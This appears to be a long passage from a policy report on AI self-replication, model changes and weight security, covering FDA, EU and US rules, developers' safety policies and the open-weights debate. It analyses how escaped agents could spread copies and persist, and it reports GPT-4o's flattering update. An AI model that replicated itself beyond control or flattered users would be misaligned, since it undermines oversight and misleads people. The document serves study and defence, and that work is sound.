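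A copy of Gemma 4 on television boxes would need about three to six days to set up a successor. Without notification, m would be about 3.0 at the fastest estimated speed and 1.2 at the slowest, so the line would grow at either speed. With quarantine, m would fall to about 1.4 at the fastest speed and 0.5 at the slowest, so the slower line would die out. The true values would be lower, because these figures assume that every attempt succeeds and that weak devices are always available. But an AI replicator might be harder to remove than Mirai, which disappeared when an owner restarted the device.

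Copies that learn could also raise m. If m is proportional to the success rate at setting up a model, the improvement from 45 to 84 per cent in Anthropic's test would raise an m of 0.6 to 1.12. The number of copies would then grow instead of shrinking because of the notes, with no change to the weights. Starting every copy from the same approved memory would prevent this, but an escaped agent may not be running under its developer's rules.

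### Barriers to escape and barriers to spread

Some barriers reduce the number of escapes, while others lower m by making copies harder to set up or quicker to remove.

| Barrier | Effect on escapes | Effect on m |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights on the developer's servers | Fewer escapes of closed models | None once a copy has the weights |
| Limits on what an agent may install or start | Fewer escapes from systems with these limits | None on machines without them |
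| Weights that run only on approved chips | Fewer working copies outside | Lower, unless someone extracts readable weights |
| Identity checks by companies that rent out computers | Fewer places for a first copy | Lower, because later copies also find fewer places |
| Good passwords and prompt software updates | Fewer places for a first copy | Lower, because break-ins fail more often |
| Monitoring for large or unusual transfers | Fewer escapes from monitored networks | Lower, because owners find copies sooner |
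| Quarantine by internet providers | None | Lower, because copies have less time to spread |

If m is above 1, reducing escapes lowers the chance that a line becomes established but does not eliminate it. In the model of copying and removal above, a single line then dies out by chance with probability 1/m. At m = 1.5, two lines in three would die out, but the chance of ten separate lines all dying out is under 2 per cent. A developer that relied only on preventing escapes would therefore need a nearly perfect record for as long as m stayed above 1.

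Anyone can deliberately release an agent built on an open-weight model, so even a perfect record by developers would not be enough. Canal told Engadget that no robust safeguard yet prevents an open-weight model from acting as a worm. Protection against these models therefore depends mainly on lowering m, and most of that work falls to device makers, internet providers and computer owners. Bailey recommends familiar measures such as software updates, isolation and good passwords. These also protect against ordinary malicious software, so they are worth having even if Anthropic's forecast is wrong.

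These measures may keep the number of copies small without eliminating them. As long as people or systems keep releasing new copies, e and N are both above zero. Zhou and Freeman recommend making it harder for replicators to spread, but also preparing for them to remain permanently.

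## Laws and company rules on changing and copying models

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary, but some governments have begun to require some of them, and AI companies have written others into their own policies. Rules on changing a model mostly specify when it needs retesting. Rules on copying mostly require developers to guard their models' weights, and few deal with a system that copies itself.

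### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices manufacturers may sell, and many of these devices now contain AI. The FDA distinguishes locked algorithms, which change only when the manufacturer releases a new version, from adaptive ones, which keep learning from the data they receive in use. According to Hogan Lovells' *An intelligent approach for regulating medical device AI* (2019), the agency had authorised only locked algorithms by then. Manufacturers had to apply again to change one significantly.

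In April 2019 the FDA suggested an alternative in its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A manufacturer would describe future changes in its first application, and the FDA would approve them together with the device. Congress gave this "predetermined change control plan" a legal basis in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the FDA's August 2025 edition keeps:

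1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, and what results the change must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests address the risks.

Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the manufacturer must follow the plan exactly and that any other significant change needs FDA review. The guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically, so a plan could in principle allow an adaptive algorithm.

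### A plan for heart-scan software

Caption Health's software uses ultrasound videos to estimate a patient's ejection fraction, the percentage of the blood in the heart's left ventricle that leaves with each beat. A clinician can edit or reject the estimate. The FDA had already cleared the software when the company applied in September 2022 to add a change control plan. Since nothing else about the software was new, the company did not have to submit new performance tests. The FDA authorised the plan in February 2023 and published a summary, *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software*.

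The plan lets Caption Health train the algorithm on more data, use additional ultrasound views, improve how the software implements its main algorithms, and make it run faster. It does not include, for example, extending the software from adults to children.

Every new version has to meet numerical criteria. The most important one compares the software with expert cardiologists, using the root mean square deviation:

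RMSD = √[(1/n) × Σ(software's estimate − expert's estimate)²]

Here n is the number of patients. When the software combines several views, its RMSD must stay within 9.2 percentage points. The RMSD was 7.21 points in the study behind the original clearance, which used scans of 186 patients from three American hospitals and universities. Under this criterion alone, an update could increase the typical error by more than a quarter and still pass, although the plan contains other criteria that may prevent this. A fixed limit at least prevents the slow drift that a developer can miss by comparing each version only with the previous one.

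The plan also restricts the reuse of test data. A minimum share of each test set must be new, and Caption Health may use a set only a limited number of times for the same purpose. Otherwise it could keep trying new versions until one passed by luck. If each inadequate version has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

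Caption Health still trains and locks each version before release, so approval of the plan did not make the algorithm adaptive. The company intends to have only one version in use in the United States. It notifies customers of an update, asks them to install it and follows up with each one. The manual gives the version history and the current performance. In June 2026 the FDA added this type of device to the federal regulations. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) lists as one of the risks that users will misunderstand a change and treat a patient wrongly, so manufacturers must explain on the label how they will make changes and tell users about them.

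The manufacturer itself checks each new version against the plan and documents the result. If a version departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under federal law, and the FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale. The manufacturer is not required to make the changes it planned.

Another provision keeps changes made under a plan from becoming the standard for clearing other devices. Many manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, manufacturers must compare their own device with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later version changed under the plan. A changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

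This approach suits the heart software because the software has one narrow task that experts can also do, so a single number measures much of its quality. A general assistant such as Claude has no single measure comparable to the ejection fraction. Its developer could still write a plan for a narrow kind of change, such as rounding the weights to fewer bits, and limit how much each safety score may worsen. A plan for "better reasoning" would be much harder to write, because nobody could list in advance all the behaviour that might change.

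### When a modified model counts as new

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider has to assess such a system before selling it and again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider specified and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties.

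For most high-risk uses, the provider will carry out the assessment itself. National authorities will supervise providers once this part of the Act applies. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaking these duties will be €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, which other companies build into their own products. The provider of such a model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act left open when somebody who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) addressed this in July 2025. As Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or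 systemic risk, and the Commission assumes that it does if

computation used for the modification > 1/3 × computation used to train the original model

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B shows how high this threshold is. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so Meta's 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. To exceed a third of this, a company would have to train the model on about 5 trillion more tokens. A company that neither knows nor can estimate how much computation the original model took has to use a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if that model poses systemic risk. The lower figure applies to Llama and corresponds to about 700 billion tokens.

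Both figures are far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as deliberate, because the Commission wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Most of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues compared failed well before 305 million tokens of retraining, about 1/16,000 of the amount needed to cross the first threshold. Someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result will therefore rarely become its provider. The threshold is only an indication, so the Commission could in principle reach a different conclusion in a particular case.

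The threshold does not apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the developer's own later changes are part of the same model's lifecycle and never create a new model. The developer's existing duties continue, and it has to keep the documentation up to date.

A company that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if it modifies a model with systemic risk, it takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

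One of those duties limits copying by requiring the provider of a model with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure well enough to prevent theft. A provider that publishes the weights still has the duties for systemic risk, although protection against theft achieves little once the weights are public.

The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models and can request their documentation. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them, again up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

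### American rules on taking weights

Stealing a company's secrets was a crime long before AI laws existed, and a jury convicted Linwei Ding of that crime. Newer American laws also place duties on companies that hold model weights.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", including by people inside the company, according to the text of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

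The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by promising modest protection and providing it. The duty also doesn't cover weights the developer has already released, or distillation, which transfers no weights.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, which is also setting up a way for the public to report them. Unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to loss of control of a model. If a spy copied a leading model's weights, the developer would therefore not have to report it under this provision unless somebody was hurt or the theft contributed to a catastrophe. This makes the reporting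 duty much less useful for recall, because the best time to search for a stolen copy is before it does any harm.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report, publishes a materially false statement about its safeguards or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. The law protects employees who assess these risks if they report violations. It does not require independent audits, so these employees may be the people most likely to notice a violation.

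SB 53 also covers modified models, but it sets no threshold like the EU's. Before releasing a "substantially modified" version of a model, a developer must publish a new transparency report. Large developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Each large developer decides in its own framework how much modification requires these disclosures. It can therefore consider changes in behaviour that a measure of computation would miss, but it can also choose a convenient definition.

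SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a covered model under their control, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the Attorney General will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

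For a few months, the United States also had a rule covering weights sent abroad with the developer's consent. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export controls to the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, even to its own servers there, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. Wilful violations of American export controls are punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so the rule's effect on the spread of weights is unknown.

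### Proposed red lines on self-replication

None of these laws bans self-replicating AI outright, but scientists have proposed limits on it for years. In January 2017, a conference at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles for AI. Under one of them, developers should apply strict safety and control measures to systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. The principle would allow self-replication with these measures, and it covers only systems designed to do so.

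In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed a stricter limit, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The limit covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Including new systems matters because an AI that cannot edit itself may still be able to build a successor, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had pointed out.

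The Beijing line concerns what a system can do, even if it has never done it. If the line is read literally, some models may already have crossed it. Some of the models that Pan and colleagues tested copied themselves without human help during the attempt, but the researchers had provided everything the models needed, which could count as help. To enforce such a line, a government would have to specify the test conditions, including what the system starts with and what defences it has to get past.

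The signatories could not enforce their statement. They urged governments to require the registration of models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to ensure that no developer in their jurisdiction crossed the red lines. In September 2025 a wider group of scientists and public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. They asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 and gave self-replication without human authorisation as an example of what it might prohibit.

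The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese national standards committee released in September 2024, lists self-replication among the ways future AI might escape human control. It offers companies advice and carries no penalties.

### What the leading developers changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included autonomous replication in the first versions of their safety policies. They later gave it a smaller role.

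| Developer | First version | Later revision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: a 50 per cent success rate on a set of autonomy tasks counted as an early sign of self-replication and required stricter safeguards | 2024: a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities led to more testing but did not automatically require stricter safeguards |
| OpenAI | 2023: a model that could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction reached the "critical" level of autonomy | 2025: replication became a research category without thresholds of its own |
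| Google DeepMind | 2024: a model reached the first autonomy level if it could acquire resources and use them to sustain copies of itself on rented hardware | 2025: the company removed this level and added levels for reasoning that could help a model undermine human control |

In these revisions, all three developers gave more weight to a model's ability to automate AI research. One argument for this is that a model that can do an AI researcher's work could probably also install a copy of itself. Another is that automated research might cause more harm than a few stray copies.

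A threshold based on AI research ability could miss a model that is mediocre at research but good at spreading copies of itself. This matters most for small models that a developer plans to publish.

Each company tests its own models against its thresholds, sometimes with help from outside evaluators, and can revise the thresholds when it chooses. Until recently, the main consequence of breaking such a policy was bad publicity. Under SB 53, large developers can now face a civil penalty for breaking their published frameworks. The law still allows them to weaken a framework first, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change.

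This gives companies a reason to promise less. For example, a court would have little reason to treat Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry as commitments. But a narrow, enforceable promise may still protect the public better than a broad one the company can ignore.

### Lineage records and revocable agents

Most of these rules apply to a named model from a known developer and can fail to cover changes to the agent built around it. Rana and Singh mention Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run. It can also combine these revisions with updates to the model, without restarting. The EU's computation threshold would not cover most of these changes.

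Rana and Singh therefore propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that asks whether an agent and the software around it form an evolutionary loop. The assessor would examine five properties:

1. The system can replicate or start new instances of itself.
2. Its prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist in later versions.
3. It can produce variants, for example by rewriting its code, fine-tuning or merging models.
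4. Something favours some variants over others, such as benchmark scores, sales or success at avoiding removal.
5. It has access to an environment, for example through a web browser, cloud computers or robots.

The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has the first four properties, and its sandbox limits the fifth. But an ordinary commercial assistant may have several too, since developers fine-tune new versions from old ones and customers prefer some versions to others. Rana and Singh want measurable thresholds but do not specify how many of the properties, or how much of each, should lead to stricter controls. If a regulator counted every case of fine-tuning and market competition, the category would include most of the industry's systems.

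They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, merged models, deployment settings and the reward models that score outputs during training. Suppose a developer merges an adapter into two models, supplies each to 50 customers, and then discovers that someone tampered with the adapter's training data. The developer could use the records to find all 100 installations. Without them, it would have to search for a fault that might appear only rarely in tests.

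The records would be hardest to keep for an agent's memory. If the agent saves a new note after every session, each session produces a new state. A developer could record each state's hash automatically, but people could not review thousands of states a day. The developer would probably have to record routine notes automatically and require human approval for changes that a new copy would inherit.

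Rana and Singh would allow the release of an agent only if it does not obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. It would also have to run in a sandbox, and an independent log would have to record its high-risk actions. The developer would have to show, in tests specified beforehand, that people can still correct the agent and shut it down in situations unlike those it was trained for.

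Finally, every variant would have to be signed and revocable. The developer would add any variant that turned out to be faulty to a list of withdrawn variants, and the machine running an agent could check the variant's signature against that list before each session. This would work on the developer's own servers and with cooperative customers, but it would not stop a copy on a machine whose owner had removed the check, or one that an agent had installed on a hijacked device.

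These conditions are more specific than the red lines from Asilomar and Beijing, and an inspector could verify several of them directly, for instance by checking for a valid signature or trying to shut the agent down. Rana and Singh hope auditors will adopt them as standards, but they do not say who would carry out the audits or what would happen to a developer that failed one.

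## What the safeguards cost in flexibility and research

Any rule about who may change an AI system has to balance preventing harmful changes against allowing corrections, because anyone who can correct the system can also corrupt it. If nobody can alter it, its faults remain. Safeguards also slow down research and give power to the people who control access.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.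 ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The fault came from the way OpenAI combined its reward signals. During this stage of training, the model writes answers, several signals score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 7.2 to 6.6. At 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.4. OpenAI thinks something like this happened when it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial.

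The update went through OpenAI's review. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. It has since added one and made behavioural problems a reason to block a launch.

OpenAI's ability to change GPT-4o let it both introduce the fault and remove it. If OpenAI had frozen the model in May 2024, it would have avoided the April update but could not have repaired any fault present from the start. The repair was quick because OpenAI could edit the prompt, had kept the earlier weights and ran every copy on servers it controlled. If customers had held the weights, each would have had to install the older version.

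### How many people should approve a change

A developer can reduce the risk of corruption by requiring several people to approve each change. Suppose five people hold keys, and a change takes effect only if at least k of them sign it. An attacker controls each key-holder with a probability of 5 per cent, and each is unavailable with a probability of 10 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker controls enough keys is

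P(malicious change) = Σ C(5, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95⁵⁻ʲ, for j from k to 5

Here C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from five. A repair fails if at least 6 − k key-holders are unavailable. The same formula gives the chance of this if 0.10 and 0.90 replace 0.05 and 0.95, and j runs from 6 − k to 5.

| Rule | Chance of a malicious change | Chance of a blocked repair |
|---|---|---|
| A sole key-holder | 5% | 10% |
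| Any one of five | 23% | 0.001% |
| Any two of five | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| Any four of five | 0.003% | 8% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring any three of the five key-holders makes both malicious changes and blocked repairs much less likely than relying on a single key-holder. Requiring all five makes a malicious change extremely unlikely but blocks two repairs in five.

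The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members study this kind of system, chose the strictest rule for its 2025 election. According to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, three trustees each held part of the key needed to reveal the result, and all three had to take part so that no two could collude. One of them lost his part, and the association had to annul the election. heise online's *WTF* comments that the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. According to the journalist Graham Turner, the association adopted a rule for the rerun under which any two of the three keys are enough. If each trustee has a 10 per cent chance of losing a key and a 5 per cent chance of colluding, as assumed before, that change would lower the chance of a lockout from 27 to 2.8 per cent and raise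 the chance of collusion from 0.01 to 0.7 per cent.

These figures assume that key-holders fail independently, but colleagues often share an office and login software. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a single event, such as a flaw in the signing software, gives an attacker all five keys. The chance of a malicious change under the three-of-five rule then rises from 0.12 to 1.1 per cent. Requiring all five signatures would only lower it to about 1 per cent. Key-holders in different organisations, with different equipment, would add more protection than extra signatures from the same office.

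The table also assumes that key-holders under an attacker's control will still sign repairs. If they refuse, the chance of a blocked repair under the three-of-five rule rises from 0.9 to 2.4 per cent. The rule also works only if nobody can get around it. According to VentureBeat, someone got around xAI's review process in May 2025.

Honest reviewers can also all make the same mistake. Fortune reported that the xAI employee who altered Grok's prompt in February 2025 thought the change would help. A second reviewer might have stopped that change, but five honest reviewers who saw only OpenAI's favourable test results would probably all have approved the April update. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something because they had talked to the model themselves. An extra reviewer is therefore most useful if they look at different evidence.

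A developer can use different rules for different actions. Restoring a recently approved version is usually safer than installing a new one, so it could require one signature instead of three, though the developer would still have to exclude versions with known flaws. New versions could also wait a day before taking effect, so that other key-holders have time to object.

### Outdated knowledge and lost learning

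The training data for Llama 3.1 8B ends in December 2023. In February 2026, when Taalas announced the HC1, a chip with that model built in, the model's knowledge was already more than two years old. An operator can supply newer facts through documents or web search, but this adds a source of information that other people can alter.

A system with fixed memory and a fixed scaffold also cannot build on its own experience. Two experiments suggest that this loss can be large. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on software repairs by rewriting its own code, and in Zhou and Freeman's tests, notes from earlier copies made a small model much better at setting up new copies. Neither experiment measured what an assistant learns over months of ordinary work, so the loss to a typical user is uncertain.

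Developers can recover some of this benefit if they let a separate copy learn, test it and then release the improved version. Medical software makers can do this under a predetermined change control plan. Customers get the improvement later, and it has to help many of them to justify the testing. This approach works well for a better way to search through files but badly for one user's preferences, which the developer could instead keep in a small, restricted memory.

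### Replacing a hardwired model

Taalas estimates that making a chip for a new model takes about two months. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. A chipmaker that tried to keep up would deliver each version shortly before the next replaced it, even with no time for testing and installation.

The delay matters more when a model has a serious fault. OpenAI removed the update that made its model flatter users within about five days, while making a new chip would have taken at least twelve times as long. An adapter might allow a faster repair, but only on a chip whose behaviour is less firmly fixed.

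Cheap hardware makes frequent replacement easier to afford, and Bajic claims that the HC1 system costs one twentieth as much to build as the alternatives. He acknowledges that its first model is "clearly not on the leading edge". This may not matter for a device with one stable task, such as turning speech into text, but a coding assistant would fall behind much sooner because programming tools keep changing.

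### Slower laboratories and fewer backups

There is little public evidence about how much strict security slows AI research. Anthropic has not published a figure from its tests of isolated environments, and RAND's experts disagreed about the effect of limits on outgoing data.

The time people lose to safeguards depends largely on how often they have to wait for approval. An engineer who needs approval 20 times a day and waits five minutes each time loses 100 minutes, about a fifth of an eight-hour day. If one approval covers a week-long experiment, the engineer loses almost no time, but the approver knows less about what will happen during the week. Researchers can avoid much of this tradeoff by using restricted software that never shows them the weights.

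Limiting the number of copies makes theft harder but accidental loss more likely. Suppose that each stored copy has a 1 per cent chance of loss and a 0.1 per cent chance of theft in a year, all independent. With one copy, the developer has a 1 per cent chance of losing the model. A second copy lowers this to 0.01 per cent and raises the chance of a theft from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, so it is worth keeping unless a theft would be at least ten times as bad as a loss. A third copy adds another 0.1 percentage points to the chance of theft but lowers the chance of loss by less than 0.01 points, so it is worth keeping only if a loss would be more than ten times as bad as a theft. A model in everyday use already has many copies on its servers, so the danger of accidental loss is greatest for older versions, which a developer may need for a rollback.

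Encrypted backups reduce this conflict because a thief also needs the key. But the developer then has to avoid losing the key, as the cryptologists' trustee did. One solution is to split the key K so that any two of three people can recover it. The developer picks a random number a and calculates

f(x) = K + ax

The three people receive f(1), f(2) and f(3). For example, if K is 7 and a is 5, they get 12, 17 and 22. Any two shares determine a straight line, and the line's value at x = 0 is the key. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one person's share reveals nothing about the key.

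### Research that needs the weights

Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Hossain and colleagues, for example, could try thousands of times to remove models' safeguards because the weights were public. With a closed model, they would have needed the developer's permission.

Pan and colleagues likewise needed open-weight models for their replication tests, because an agent can copy a model only if it can access its weights. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used four open-weight models to measure how much hidden data could get past their monitor. Research on open-weight models can therefore help protect the weights that developers keep secret.

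Published weights also let other people repeat an experiment. OpenAI withdrew the April version of GPT-4o and did not publish its weights, so outside researchers can no longer test explanations of why it flattered users. They can study similar behaviour in other models, but those models may flatter users for different reasons.

But publishing weights does not make a model accessible to every researcher. A model with two trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at one byte per parameter. Loading it takes 25 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and retraining it takes many more. Hossain and colleagues mostly tested small models, and those results do not always apply to large ones.

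Shevlane suggested two ways to study a closed model's internal workings. Researchers could upload an analysis program for the developer to run on the model, or approved researchers could have deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone reproduce the model. He left open how much detail a developer could safely reveal. A developer that controls access can turn down research that might embarrass it, so the arrangement would be more credible if an outside body decided which projects went ahead.

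Some research requires neither weights nor special access. Users found the February 2025 instruction by reading Grok's prompt. For many questions about how a product behaves, a published prompt and a record of changes would help more than the weights.

### Power over a model that many people use

Change control does not protect users from a change that the people in charge want. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI had given the chatbot new instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. xAI made this change itself, so a rule requiring company approval would not have stopped it. Publishing the instructions let users criticise the change but gave them no say in it.

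Governments can also use a developer's control over its models. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer. The suspension was temporary, but it showed that one decision could quickly remove a model from service worldwide.

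The power to shut a system down quickly also makes a recall possible. If the government had been right about a serious danger, a fast shutdown would have been valuable. But customers had no other copy to use while someone checked whether the danger was real.

Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the episode increased interest in open models. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 per cent in January to 33 per cent in June. Most of that period was before the order, and closed models were also getting more expensive, so the suspension can explain only part of the fall.

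China may restrict its own developers too. A proposal in October 2026 would control the export of weights and source code for the most capable models trained on what China calls "important data". These include models with at least two trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt. A temporary duty to register exports took effect immediately, although the rules were still a draft, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

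Shevlane anticipated the objection that keeping models on developers' servers would concentrate power. He replied that publishing weights does not spread power as widely as people assume. It lets each user run the model but gives them no say in how others use it. Access to a tool also does not always bring the power to use it on other people. Employees, for example, cannot use surveillance software on their boss just because it is free to download. He proposed that governments or independent bodies set rules for access, and that a shared platform host models from many developers.

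His argument is a good reason not to equate downloads with democracy, but the worry about relying on a single supplier remains. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep using it after the developer raises the price, closes the service or receives a government order. Giving a government more control over access would not provide that protection. A stronger arrangement would divide the power. For example, a long suspension could require approval from both the developer and an independent body, while either could order a short one in an emergency.

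### The case for open weights

In July 2026 a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter that Microsoft says more than 270 companies and organisations have signed. The signatories argue that open weights let universities, small companies and public institutions build on advanced models without paying to train their own. They also say that customers can choose a model that suits the task, adapt it and keep their data on their own machines, and that the resulting competition lowers prices and keeps a few suppliers from controlling an essential technology.

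On safety, the signatories argue that a closed model can fail, or thieves can break in, without outsiders noticing. If everyone depends on a few such models, one failure affects many people. With open weights, many independent teams can look for faults and develop safeguards. The signatories also say that defenders of computer systems need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They acknowledge that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose banning open weights on these grounds, and want protections that address demonstrated harms.

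Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* also argues that a country that depends on a foreign supplier can lose access overnight because of another government's decision, as happened in June. If the country has its own copy of an open model, it can keep using it.

### The case for restriction

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded to the letter a few days later. He rejected a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worries about models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or biological attack. Nobody can withdraw the weights of such a model after release, even if testers later discover a dangerous ability. It is also very difficult to monitor its users or add safeguards.

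Amodei also disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take several years even in the best case. He therefore wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He accepts that these tests would have to be global to work.

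Both sides have commercial interests. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the large companies behind the letter do business with open models, and cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese ones. OpenAI also signed the letter. Hindustan Times points out that Amodei's preferred measures, including chip controls, favour companies that already have a lot of computing power. These interests are a reason to examine the claims carefully, but they don't settle which side is right.

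The main disagreement is about whether defenders can keep up with attackers. The comparison with open-source software is persuasive for faults that users want to fix. Users of a program with a security flaw have a reason to install the repaired version, but someone who intends to misuse a model has no reason to replace it with a safer one. Wide access to models can still help defenders find flaws in software, where one repair can protect millions of computers. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because vaccines can't be distributed the way software updates can.

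Keeping a model's weights private achieves less if an equally capable open model appears a few months later. For harms that would take years to prepare for, one company's decision to withhold its weights offers little protection unless other developers do the same.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A safeguard is worth having if

reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm > direct cost + harm from slower correction + lost benefits

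Suppose hardwiring a model would eliminate a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of tampering that would do $100 million of damage, saving $100,000 a year on average. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance each year of an ordinary fault that costs $20,000 a day, and that waiting for a new chip delays the repair by 60 days. The expected cost of the delay is $120,000 a year, so hardwiring would lose more than it saves, even if the chips were free. An adapter that could repair half of these faults immediately would reduce this cost to $60,000 a year, but it would also have to be secure against tampering.

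The size of each term depends on the system. The table gives the conditions that matter most for each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Worth its cost when |
|---|---|
| Hashes, signatures and lineage records | Almost always for the developer's own systems, because they cost little and do not prevent repairs |
| Approval by several people | A change would affect many users, and a quick rollback needs fewer signatures |
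| A fixed scaffold and starting memory | Predictable behaviour matters more than learning from each user |
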